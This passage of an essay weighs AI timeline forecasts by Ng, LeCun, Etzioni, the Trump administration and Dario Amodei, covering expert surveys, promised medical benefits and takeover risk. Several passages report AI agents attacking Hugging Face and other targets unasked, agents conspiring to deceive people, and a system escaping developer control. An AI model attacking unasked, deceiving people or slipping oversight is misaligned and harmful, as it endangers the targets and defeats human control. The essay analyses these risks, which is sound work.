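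The third prominent sceptic was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He gave his AI timeline to Carmichael (2016) in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*.

| | Benefits | Takeover by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Many driverless buses by 2019, mass production by 2021, nearly every industry transformed within "several years" of 2017 | Hundreds or thousands of years away, if ever |
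| LeCun | Safer cars "soon", better medicine "immediate" | Extremely unlikely, and at least a few decades away |
| Etzioni | Fairly sophisticated helper bots by about 2021, driving only a hobby by about 2041 | Reasonable to think about for 2066, 2116 or later |

### Etzioni's survey and the one it was meant to refute

Etzioni wanted to know whether other experts agreed with him. In March 2016 the AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. In the survey, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

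Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni had asked the fellows only for a date, so he couldn't know whether they saw a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They wrote that an equally fair headline would have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They added that by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change.

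The form of the question added to the problem, because a fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2041 and one who gave it a 1% chance would both have ticked "more than 25 years". Someone deciding whether to prepare for a danger needs to know which of them is right.

Bostrom had used a survey that did collect probabilities and did cover harm. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers that 170 of the 549 people approached gave in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked them when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person and, supposing such AI existed, how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run. The dates below are medians, and the chances of each outcome are averages.

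| | All 170 respondents | The 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of such AI by | 2022 | 2024 |
| 50% chance by | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% chance by | 2075 | 2070 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 24% | 20% |
| Chance of a bad outcome short of catastrophe | 13% | 13% |
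| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 8% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to mainstream opinion, because many of the other respondents had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Those conference groups put the chance of catastrophe at 18% and 24%. But the right-hand column covers only the 29 people out of 100 who replied, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

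Still, the two surveys hardly conflict on dates. Someone who expected human-level AI around 2050, and gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years, would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. They could also think, as the most-cited researchers did on average, that human-level AI had an 8% chance of ending in catastrophe, but Etzioni had treated a late date as if it were a low probability of harm.

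In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by the value of his data and wrote that "time will tell". The first ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, so the fellows were right to avoid that option. But only six of the 80 chose the years from 2026 to 2041, which looks like far too few now that serious forecasters give sizeable odds to AI that matches top experts by the end of 2027.

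### Aiming at success while predicting failure

Russell has a more general complaint about this kind of reassurance. The field has long aimed to build AI at or above human level, and companies and governments pay researchers to pursue that goal. Success could be dangerous, because a very capable system might pursue an objective that its designers specified badly. When the public asks about this danger, some researchers answer that success is too far off to worry about. Russell objects that they are asking people to feel safe because the researchers will fail at a job they are doing everything they can to succeed at. He thinks they owe the public an account of what happens if they succeed.

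Dafoe and Russell cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. They picked a memorable case, but plenty of scientists have been right to call something far off.

Researchers can also work towards a goal they expect to take 50 years without contradicting themselves, as those in fusion power do. Russell's argument is stronger against someone who admits to not knowing the date, as both Ng and LeCun did. Ng wrote on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". In *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle*, a 2016 essay for the Collège de France, LeCun said that machines would not be truly intelligent until researchers solved unsupervised learning, meaning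 learning from raw observation, as babies do. He wrote that this might take many years or several decades, and that nobody knew. Someone that uncertain should give some probability to early dates, but neither man seems to have allowed for them when reassuring people.

The time needed to prepare matters as well. Dafoe and Russell point out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem of badly specified objectives in 1960. It was still unsolved in 2016. If a solution needs 30 years of work and the danger is 40 years off, the work has to start within ten years. In his essay, LeCun accepts that people will have to align machines' values with human ones, but he leaves the question for "a few decades" later, when people can think about designing truly intelligent machines. By then there might be very little time left to answer it.

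### Did the promised benefits need only narrow AI?

The sceptics' best defence is that their timelines for benefits and for danger were about two different technologies. A program that spots tumours uses supervised learning, meaning it has learned one task from examples that people have labelled, and it can't plan a takeover. Ng said in 2016 that the near-term benefits came from supervised learning. His rule of thumb, which the website Boys Who Cried AI quotes from Harvard Business Review, was that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Etzioni pointed out that superhuman skill at Go doesn't carry over to other tasks. When his institute offered a prize for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, no entrant scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

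On this view, the capabilities really would arrive at different times, so a gap of several decades between a tumour detector and a superintelligence is not suspicious. Much of what the three men promised fits this view. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, LeCun said he expected the gains in healthcare to begin with radiology and dermatology, where prototypes already worked. Ng said each business would need AI customised for it, which suggests that his claim about transforming every industry referred to many narrow systems, though it sounds like a claim about general AI.

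Driving was harder than they expected. Ng knew that machine learning couldn't prepare a vehicle for every rare event on the road, so he proposed fixed bus routes, where he thought such events could be avoided. He also suggested that construction workers carry a radio beacon, because a car might not understand a raised hand. Driverless Future objected that pedestrians, oil spills and floods also turn up on well-mapped routes. In 2021 driverless vehicles were still running only as small services in a few places, far from full-scale mass production. This missed deadline doesn't undermine the narrow-AI defence, because a car that can drive itself still can't take over the world.

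LeCun made his biggest promise in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), where he said he wanted to build software with enough language and common sense to hold a basic conversation. He thought it might come to know people well enough to show them what they needed to see, whether or not they would enjoy it. "The revolution is on the way," he said. In an essay a few months later, he named common sense, along with the general ability to learn new skills, as the main thing machines lacked. He was therefore relying on the same breakthrough for both the helpful assistant and truly intelligent machines. He gave no year for the assistant, so this doesn't show that his timelines were inconsistent, but anyone who expected it soon should also have expected general AI sooner. When chatbots of roughly this kind reached the public in 2022, they were general-purpose systems.

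Etzioni hoped for software that would read medical studies, understand how drugs interact and stop doctors from making fatal mistakes. Such software would also need more than pattern recognition. He later listed AI doctors and fully self-driving cars among the warning signs that AGI was near, which closely links the benefits he looked forward to with the danger he considered remote.

The defence also undermines one of the sceptics' own arguments, though they didn't acknowledge this. Etzioni had complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" leave out AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. But if narrow AI can prevent them, society can have those benefits and still be very cautious about superintelligence, so the benefits are no argument against such caution. Dafoe and Russell compared the complaint to telling engineers who study nuclear meltdowns that they have forgotten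 about cheap electricity.

### What they have said since

LeCun's estimate of how long human-level AI would take barely changed between 2016 and 2024. In his 2016 essay he gave it "many years or several decades", and in April 2017 he told Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, that human-level machines were decades off. In 2024 he said that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025). His expected date had therefore moved back by roughly eight years, while many other forecasters were bringing theirs forward.

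Yann LeCun's reason is that he doesn't think the leading companies are building the right thing. In the recent interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, he called large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, useful but fundamentally limited by their reliance on language. In 2023, he and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. AI's abilities in 2026 make that claim hard to defend, although developers now train their models on much more than text.

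The date also matters less to LeCun than his critics tend to assume. He puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He argued in 2016 that machines would have no drive to preserve themselves or to seize resources unless their designers built one in. If he is right, human-level AI would be no more dangerous in 2027 than in 2060, and he could bring his date for the benefits forward by decades without changing his view of the danger. Muehlhauser answered that a system could harm people without built-in malice, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Better forecasts of capability won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how AI systems come to have goals.

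Etzioni (2025) still named the same two benefits as in 2016, fewer medical errors and fewer of the 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, but no longer gave a date for either. He had since founded TrueMedia, a group that worked to detect political deepfakes, so he took at least one present-day danger seriously.

Ng still called AGI overhyped in 2025, but that is an opinion about publicity and doesn't show whether he stands by "hundreds of years". The evidence he gave for his Mars remark is out of date, because machine translation has improved enormously since 2015, but Brookings still cited the remark in July 2025 when arguing that dangerous AI was not an urgent research priority. The Brookings article says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concludes that plenty of time remained to make superintelligence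 safe. It also cites a survey published that March by the AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni had polled nine years earlier. In the survey, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, but a researcher could agree with them and still expect AGI by 2030 through some other approach. Little more than a year after the Brookings article, METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

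## The Trump administration: transformation soon, danger a hoax

Unlike a researcher, a government can turn its view of AI timelines into policy. Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, his administration has promised enormous benefits from AI, usually without saying when they will come. Its statements about AI's dangers have varied much more.

| Date | Statement | Benefits | Dangers |
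|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Industrial revolution, information revolution and renaissance "all at once", no date | Security risks possible "in the near future" |
| August 2025 | David Sacks's post | Strong progress, but AGI is overhyped | "Doomer narratives were wrong", though the situation could change |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Productivity of science doubled "within a decade" | No date |
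| 14 September 2026 | Trump's posts | None mentioned | Takeover and "all other things bad" are a hoax |
| 21 September 2026 | Trump's post | Bigger than the Industrial Revolution, no date | A hoax, but law enforcement will step in if necessary |
| 4 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence Force" | Bigger than the Industrial Revolution, no date | A promise to protect Americans, no details |
| 8 November 2026 | Trump on *60 Minutes* | None mentioned | Manageable, and guardrails are acceptable |

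### The official promises of 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by promising two revolutions and a renaissance. It says that AI will help Americans make new drugs and materials, find new ways to harness energy and achieve breakthroughs in mathematical theory. The plan gives no dates for these benefits, and it later describes two obstacles that would delay them however capable AI became. It calls slow adoption the main bottleneck, with healthcare among the slowest sectors, and warns that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments.

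The plan comes closest to giving a date when it discusses danger. It says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also recommends that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. Its section on biology says that AI "will" unlock cures, but only that it "could" help people make harmful pathogens.

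The plan is less even-handed about jobs. It promises that AI will complement people's work and not replace it, then recommends paying for the rapid retraining of workers whom AI displaces.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, on 24 November 2025. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) in the Federal Register, compares it to the Manhattan Project and tells the Department of Energy to build a platform where AI agents test hypotheses and automate research. The order's deadlines all apply to officials. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 270 days (until 21 August 2026) to try to show the platform working on one of them, and a year to report on progress.

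The order sets no date for any discovery, but the department set a deadline for the whole programme. In *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), a press release from the same day, it promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Doubling productivity in ten years would require average growth of about 7% a year. The release doesn't specify how the department will measure productivity.

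These documents don't use AI timelines selectively. They treat some dangers as near because a hacker or weapons-maker may need little more than the AI itself, and they give no dates for the benefits while acknowledging that hospitals and laboratories are slow. They also don't deny that AI can surprise the people who build it. The plan acknowledges that AI developers often can't explain why a system produced a particular output, and it recommends research on controlling AI.

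### Sacks's argument from a close race

David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, was one of three officials who signed the plan's introduction. A month later he argued on X that events had refuted the "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprints his argument in full in a post titled *David Sacks is correct*.

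According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. But the leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another with each new release, which he said "shouldn't be possible" during a rapid takeoff. The models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. Sacks concluded that no takeoff was happening and that the predictions of doom based on one were wrong.

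The argument is sound as a test of whether one company had already taken off by August 2025. It also counts against stories in which a single project ends up ruling the world, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* presented as the post's main lesson. But it is much weaker evidence about later years. People who expected a takeoff mostly expected it to begin once AI could do AI research, and in *AI 2027*, published four months before the post, that happens in 2027. They too would have expected the models of 2025 to be close together in capability.

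Seeing a close race in 2025 should change anyone's estimate of a takeoff by 2030 very little. As an invented example, suppose someone gives the takeoff a 50% chance and thinks a close race is 90% likely if the takeoff is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. After seeing the close race, they should lower their estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49%.

A takeoff could also happen at several companies together. If AI doubles the speed of research at all five of the American companies Sacks counted, they can keep overtaking one another while the whole group accelerates. The evidence from 2026 points this way. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic concerns the pace of research, and companies can stay close to one another at any pace. Sacks's observations could therefore all still be true while his conclusion has become much less secure. Those observations are also harder to check than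 in 2025, because Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, and a ranking of public models can't show how far ahead a private one is.

Still, the pace of research could double without producing a godlike superintelligence. Tadepalli's objection that the last step may need data from fields outside AI research applies here. Sacks himself wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

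Sacks was also calm because he thought AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. People had to prompt them heavily and check their output. That was a fair description of most use in 2025. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report, a series of hacks showed that AI agents could conspire to deceive people. An agent can do such harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it, without choosing its own ultimate goal.

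Sacks's evidence of a close race makes a takeover by one dominant system look more remote, but it also makes AI-assisted crime look nearer. He noted that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. If so, a dangerous ability that appears in one company's model will soon appear in its rivals' models, and then in models anyone can download. That shortens the period in which Toner wants defenders to prepare.

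### Can AGI be overhyped and the transformation still real?

Sacks wrote that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". This is consistent, because both a catastrophe and the grandest benefits would require the ability he doubted. Marginal Revolution argued explicitly that recent progress didn't support the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian".

The same doubt is harder to reconcile with the promises that Sacks had signed in July. One answer is that the promises require only widespread use of AI much like today's. The plan's examples include predicting protein structures and reading ancient scrolls, and the Energy Department's 7% a year doesn't obviously require a machine as capable as a scientist. Breakthroughs in mathematical theory and agents that automate research come closer to requiring general ability, but a government could get much of the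 promised growth without them.

A person could thus have held the whole official position of 2025 without contradiction: AI would be very useful, criminals and hostile states might soon misuse it, and superintelligence wasn't coming soon enough to worry about. But the reassurance depended on doubting that superintelligence would come soon.

### "Super intelligence" and the hoax

By September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were asking for slower development or more government oversight. Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts. He called talk of AI taking over the world or "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, he phoned a technology conference during an interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and assured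 the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) quotes a post of 21 September in which Trump said AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself". He said he wouldn't stifle its growth and promised to "only encourage AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)". In the same post, he called the talk of killer robots a bigger hoax than climate change.

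Trump called the danger a hoax. Raw Story's summary was that he had insisted robots would not attack people "any time soon", but he hadn't said that. The summary implies that the danger is far off, whereas Trump denied that it existed, so he gave no timeline that new evidence about capabilities could change.

His post therefore isn't a selective timeline in the strict sense, because it dates neither the benefit nor the risk. The benefit's urgency comes from Trump's claims that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and that America is leading now. A current lead matters most if the benefit is fairly near.

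Denying the danger is in one way harder to defend than predicting that superintelligence is far off. A superintelligence would have the abilities a takeover requires, so someone who expects one can't dismiss the danger by saying AI will be too weak, as Sacks did. They need to argue that such a system would never have harmful goals, or that people would always be able to stop it. LeCun has offered an argument of the first kind, that machines have no drive to preserve themselves, but Trump's post doesn't address how AI systems come to have goals.

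Trump may have meant less by "super intelligence", though. "AI or, SI" reads like two names for the same thing, and he may prefer "super" because it sounds better than "artificial". If so, he was promising a very large industry, not a machine that outthinks everyone, and his promise conflicts less with his denial of the danger. But then his reassurance doesn't address the company leaders' worries, which were about a different technology.

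### Softer statements in October and November

On 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He repeated the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and said the group would protect and improve American lives. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he outlined no specific actions or oversight. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force was to consult AI companies, religious organisations, consumers and the operators of critical infrastructure.

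A month later Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI's risks were manageable. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on guardrails.

Saying that the risks need managing implies they are real, so this was a change from September, at least in words. He may have meant only that lesser risks were now worth managing, and still considered takeover a hoax, but in September he had dismissed "all other things bad" as well. Reuters found it unclear how far the new openness went.

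Trump gave no new evidence about AI that would let outsiders check why he had changed his position. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records that the interview was broadcast five days after his party lost both houses of Congress. He would need Democratic votes for almost any law, which could explain his offer to work with Democrats, whatever he believed about AI. He may equally have changed his position because of something he learned from the company leaders he met in the autumn.

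### China, law enforcement and failed alarms

The administration's best-known reason for developing AI quickly is the race with China. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that America could lose the race if its states passed 1,200 different AI laws. Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* that Chinese models were already matching Western ones on some reasoning tasks. If a rival will build the same systems anyway, an American slowdown might give up the benefits without removing the danger.

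This is a serious argument about the consequences of delay, but it isn't evidence about when AI will become dangerous. If anything, a race brings that date forward, because each side has less time to test its systems. The argument is strongest if the danger is real and near, because then it matters a great deal who controls the most powerful AI. The Action Plan made this argument when it said that risks in American models were a preview of what adversaries would have "in the near future". Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax can still want to win the race for economic and military reasons, but can't cite the danger as another reason.

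Trump's second defence is that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". A safeguard that works in time can justify a late date for a danger. Police and prosecutors deter people from using AI for fraud or hacking, and they can break up a plot before anyone carries it out. The government can also act early against a company, as it did when it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Trump claimed credit for stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

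But most criminal law works by punishing people afterwards, and the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI system. If a system slipped out of its developers' control, officials would have to notice quickly and still be able to shut it down. That depends on tests and monitoring set up beforehand, such as the evaluations of dangerous capabilities that the Action Plan recommends. The promise to rein things in therefore implies that there may be a danger, and it is a reason to fund those safeguards.

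His third defence is that earlier warnings were wrong. He wrote that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming". In general, a group that keeps predicting disasters that don't happen deserves less trust the next time.

His example is poor. The people he was answering in September ran AI companies and weren't known for climate campaigning. Raw Story pointed out that NASA has refuted his claim that the planet had been cooling. He also didn't say which forecast he meant. If it was the talk of "twelve years" that followed a 2018 United Nations climate report, that period doesn't end until 2030, and the report was about cutting emissions in time to limit warming, not about everyone dying.

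Failed forecasts about AI would be more relevant. There have been plenty, but many promised benefits. Kurzweil expected longevity escape velocity by 2021 and Baidu hoped for a driverless shuttle before 2019, so a listener who trusts warnings less because of past failures should also trust talk of a new industrial revolution less. Todd found that most groups of forecasters had recently expected too little from AI, which doesn't support the argument that nothing much will happen.

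A long run of false alarms can justify spending less on a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is a hoax, because some risk remains. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next alarm is real as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* false ones. It is only a rough guide, because it treats all alarms as alike. After 20 false alarms, the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The planner in the earlier example, who could avert a loss of 50 by spending 1, should prepare whenever the chance is above 2%. It would take 49 false alarms for the chance to fall below that. If preparing cost more or worked less well, fewer would be enough.

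### The interests each side alleges

Basu explains Trump's enthusiasm mostly in political terms. AI gives him a race that America is winning, a booming stock market, huge construction projects and technology leaders who compete for his attention. Basu thinks Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own, and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

Money is also involved. On the morning of Trump's first posts, shares slipped because a slower build-out of AI could reduce demand for chips and construction materials. Huang, who agreed with Trump by phone that there was too much alarm, runs a company that sells those chips. Sacks has spent much of his career investing in technology, an industry that mostly prefers light regulation, but his background doesn't affect the strength of his argument about clustering models.

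The administration alleges that those warning about AI have interests of their own. Sacks has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and growing competition from open-source AI. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

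These accusations are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". But the suspicion about open-source competition makes sense only if regulation would help the big companies, presumably by burdening cheaper rivals more. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar point in 2025, when he said that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The executives' warnings could be self-serving if Vance is right, but if the rules would ruin them, as Trump suggested, they are arguing against their own interests, which is usually a reason to take people more seriously.

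## Dario Amodei and Anthropic: cures and catastrophe within the same decade

Dario Amodei, one of the company leaders whose warnings Trump called a hoax, expects AI to bring both great benefits and great danger soon. He started out as a biologist and now runs Anthropic. Between October 2024 and November 2026, he wrote a series of essays saying when he expected the benefits and dangers to arrive. He then repeated his forecast of cures in a video for potential buyers of Anthropic's shares.

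### A century of biology in five to ten years

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI could do for people if everything went right. The essay is about "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. This is a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person working remotely could do, and could work on a task by itself for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could run laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and it would far exceed most definitions of AGI.

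He then asked how much such a system would speed up biology. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks more intelligence would bring these discoveries faster, partly because the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some also come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guessed that the rate would rise at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

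Amodei was very sceptical of a hundredfold rise, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Scientists may lack the data to choose between theories, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Nobody can get around the laws of physics, and societies put legal limits on trials. A cancer cure might therefore take some minimum time however intelligent the AI is. A chain of work that would take people 50 years can fit into five only if at most five of the 50 are spent waiting for cells, animals and patients. He thinks AI would find ways around some of the waiting, and that trials go faster when a drug works very well, as the Covid vaccines did.

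Amodei counted his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He converted the forecast to calendar time only once, when he imagined the cures arriving in 7 to 12 years and called that an aggressive timeline. Counting from October 2024, that meant late 2031 to late 2036.

### The same AI as a danger

In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that AI at this level raised "civilizational concerns" for him. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere around 2027. They might have hostile goals of their own, or terrorists might use them to cause destruction. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work or destabilize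 the world by changing it too quickly.

Amodei thought there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. His earliest date had therefore slipped from 2026 to about 2027 in 15 months. He gave no date for a catastrophe and wrote that he didn't mean to suggest one was certain, or even likely. He rejected the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power, but he worried that AI systems are unpredictable and that some of their strange behaviour may prove both persistent and destructive. He thought people had good odds of overcoming the risks if they acted decisively.

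By September, Amodei was more alarmed. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by the cyberattack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with equally bad goals could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

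In the same essay he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He had given the same range in 2024, but he was now counting from September 2026 instead of from the arrival of powerful AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence. Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

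### "Relics of the past"

Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November 2026 with a video about 42 minutes long, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). A few seconds of it got most of the attention. Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026).

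EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted that his 2024 date depended on powerful AI. He kept a version of that condition in an earlier interview, telling CBS's *60 Minutes* that medicine could advance ten times as fast if AI could work alongside the best scientists, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (凤凰网, 2026). In the video he added a different condition, saying that people could create an "age of miracles" if "we do this right".

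The calendar date had hardly moved, since less than a decade from November 2026 means before November 2036, close to the end of the range he gave in 2024. Dropping the condition is reasonable if powerful AI is close, and the autumn 2026 forecast from Lifland and colleagues suggests it may be.

But the date depends on an unstated forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives in late 2027, there are nine years before Amodei's deadline, which covers most of his range of five to ten. If it arrives in late 2029, there are seven. If it arrives after late 2031, even his fastest schedule misses the deadline. A listener who expects powerful AI in 2035 should therefore reject the promise about cures, even if they agree with everything Amodei says about biology.

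He had also set a different goal for each disease in 2024.

| Disease | What Amodei thought possible in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 95% fewer deaths and new cases, or better, though some rare types might persist |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, though existing damage might be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease | Better treatment, building on a fall in deaths of more than half |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions, with more difficulty where the brain's structure differs |

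By this account, many people who have Alzheimer's today would still have it in 2036. The goal for cancer, a 95% cut in death rates, was ambitious even for a compressed century. Amodei noted that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years.

### The warnings in the share filing

Two weeks before the video, on 26 October, Anthropic had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. According to a chart in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), that section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

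*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that more autonomous systems might cause large-scale harm without human direction. The quoted warnings include no dates for these risks. The founders' letter in the filing was more cautious than the video about benefits too. The seven founders wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and would "potentially" cure the diseases they listed.

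The length of the risk section in Anthropic's S-1 doesn't show how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is, because companies have to disclose risks and have good legal reasons to leave nothing out. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with AI's goals as ordinary ones. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and playing down the danger "quite a lot".

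The offering documents therefore included a date for the cures but not for the catastrophe, and investors had to read Amodei's essays to find both dates.

### Replies from Lauterbach, doctors and Anthropic

Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. His list did not include heart disease, one of the diseases Amodei had called easier in 2024. Business Insider reported that doctors and a biotech executive had also objected.

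"Impossible" is a strong word for a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If Lauterbach thinks powerful AI won't arrive in time, he disagrees with Amodei about the capability date. If he thinks even a country of geniuses would need more than ten years, he disagrees about the lag, and better AI models wouldn't change his mind. The second position has some support in Amodei's own essay, where he wrote that experiments on people often take years and studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. For example, researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait to see whether healthy people stay healthy.

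An Anthropic representative responded by telling Business Insider that the company had opened a laboratory in San Francisco to explore how AI could support basic research in biology, as 박 (2026) reported in South Korea in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*. The company had also bought several biotech start-ups and, in October, announced its own drug discovery effort. In their letter, the founders wrote that Anthropic's work could cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes".

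None of this gives much reason to expect the cures by 2036. A company would want a laboratory whether it expected to help end four diseases by then or to need 30 years. Faster reports save months at the end of a trial, but they don't shorten the time patients have to take the drug.

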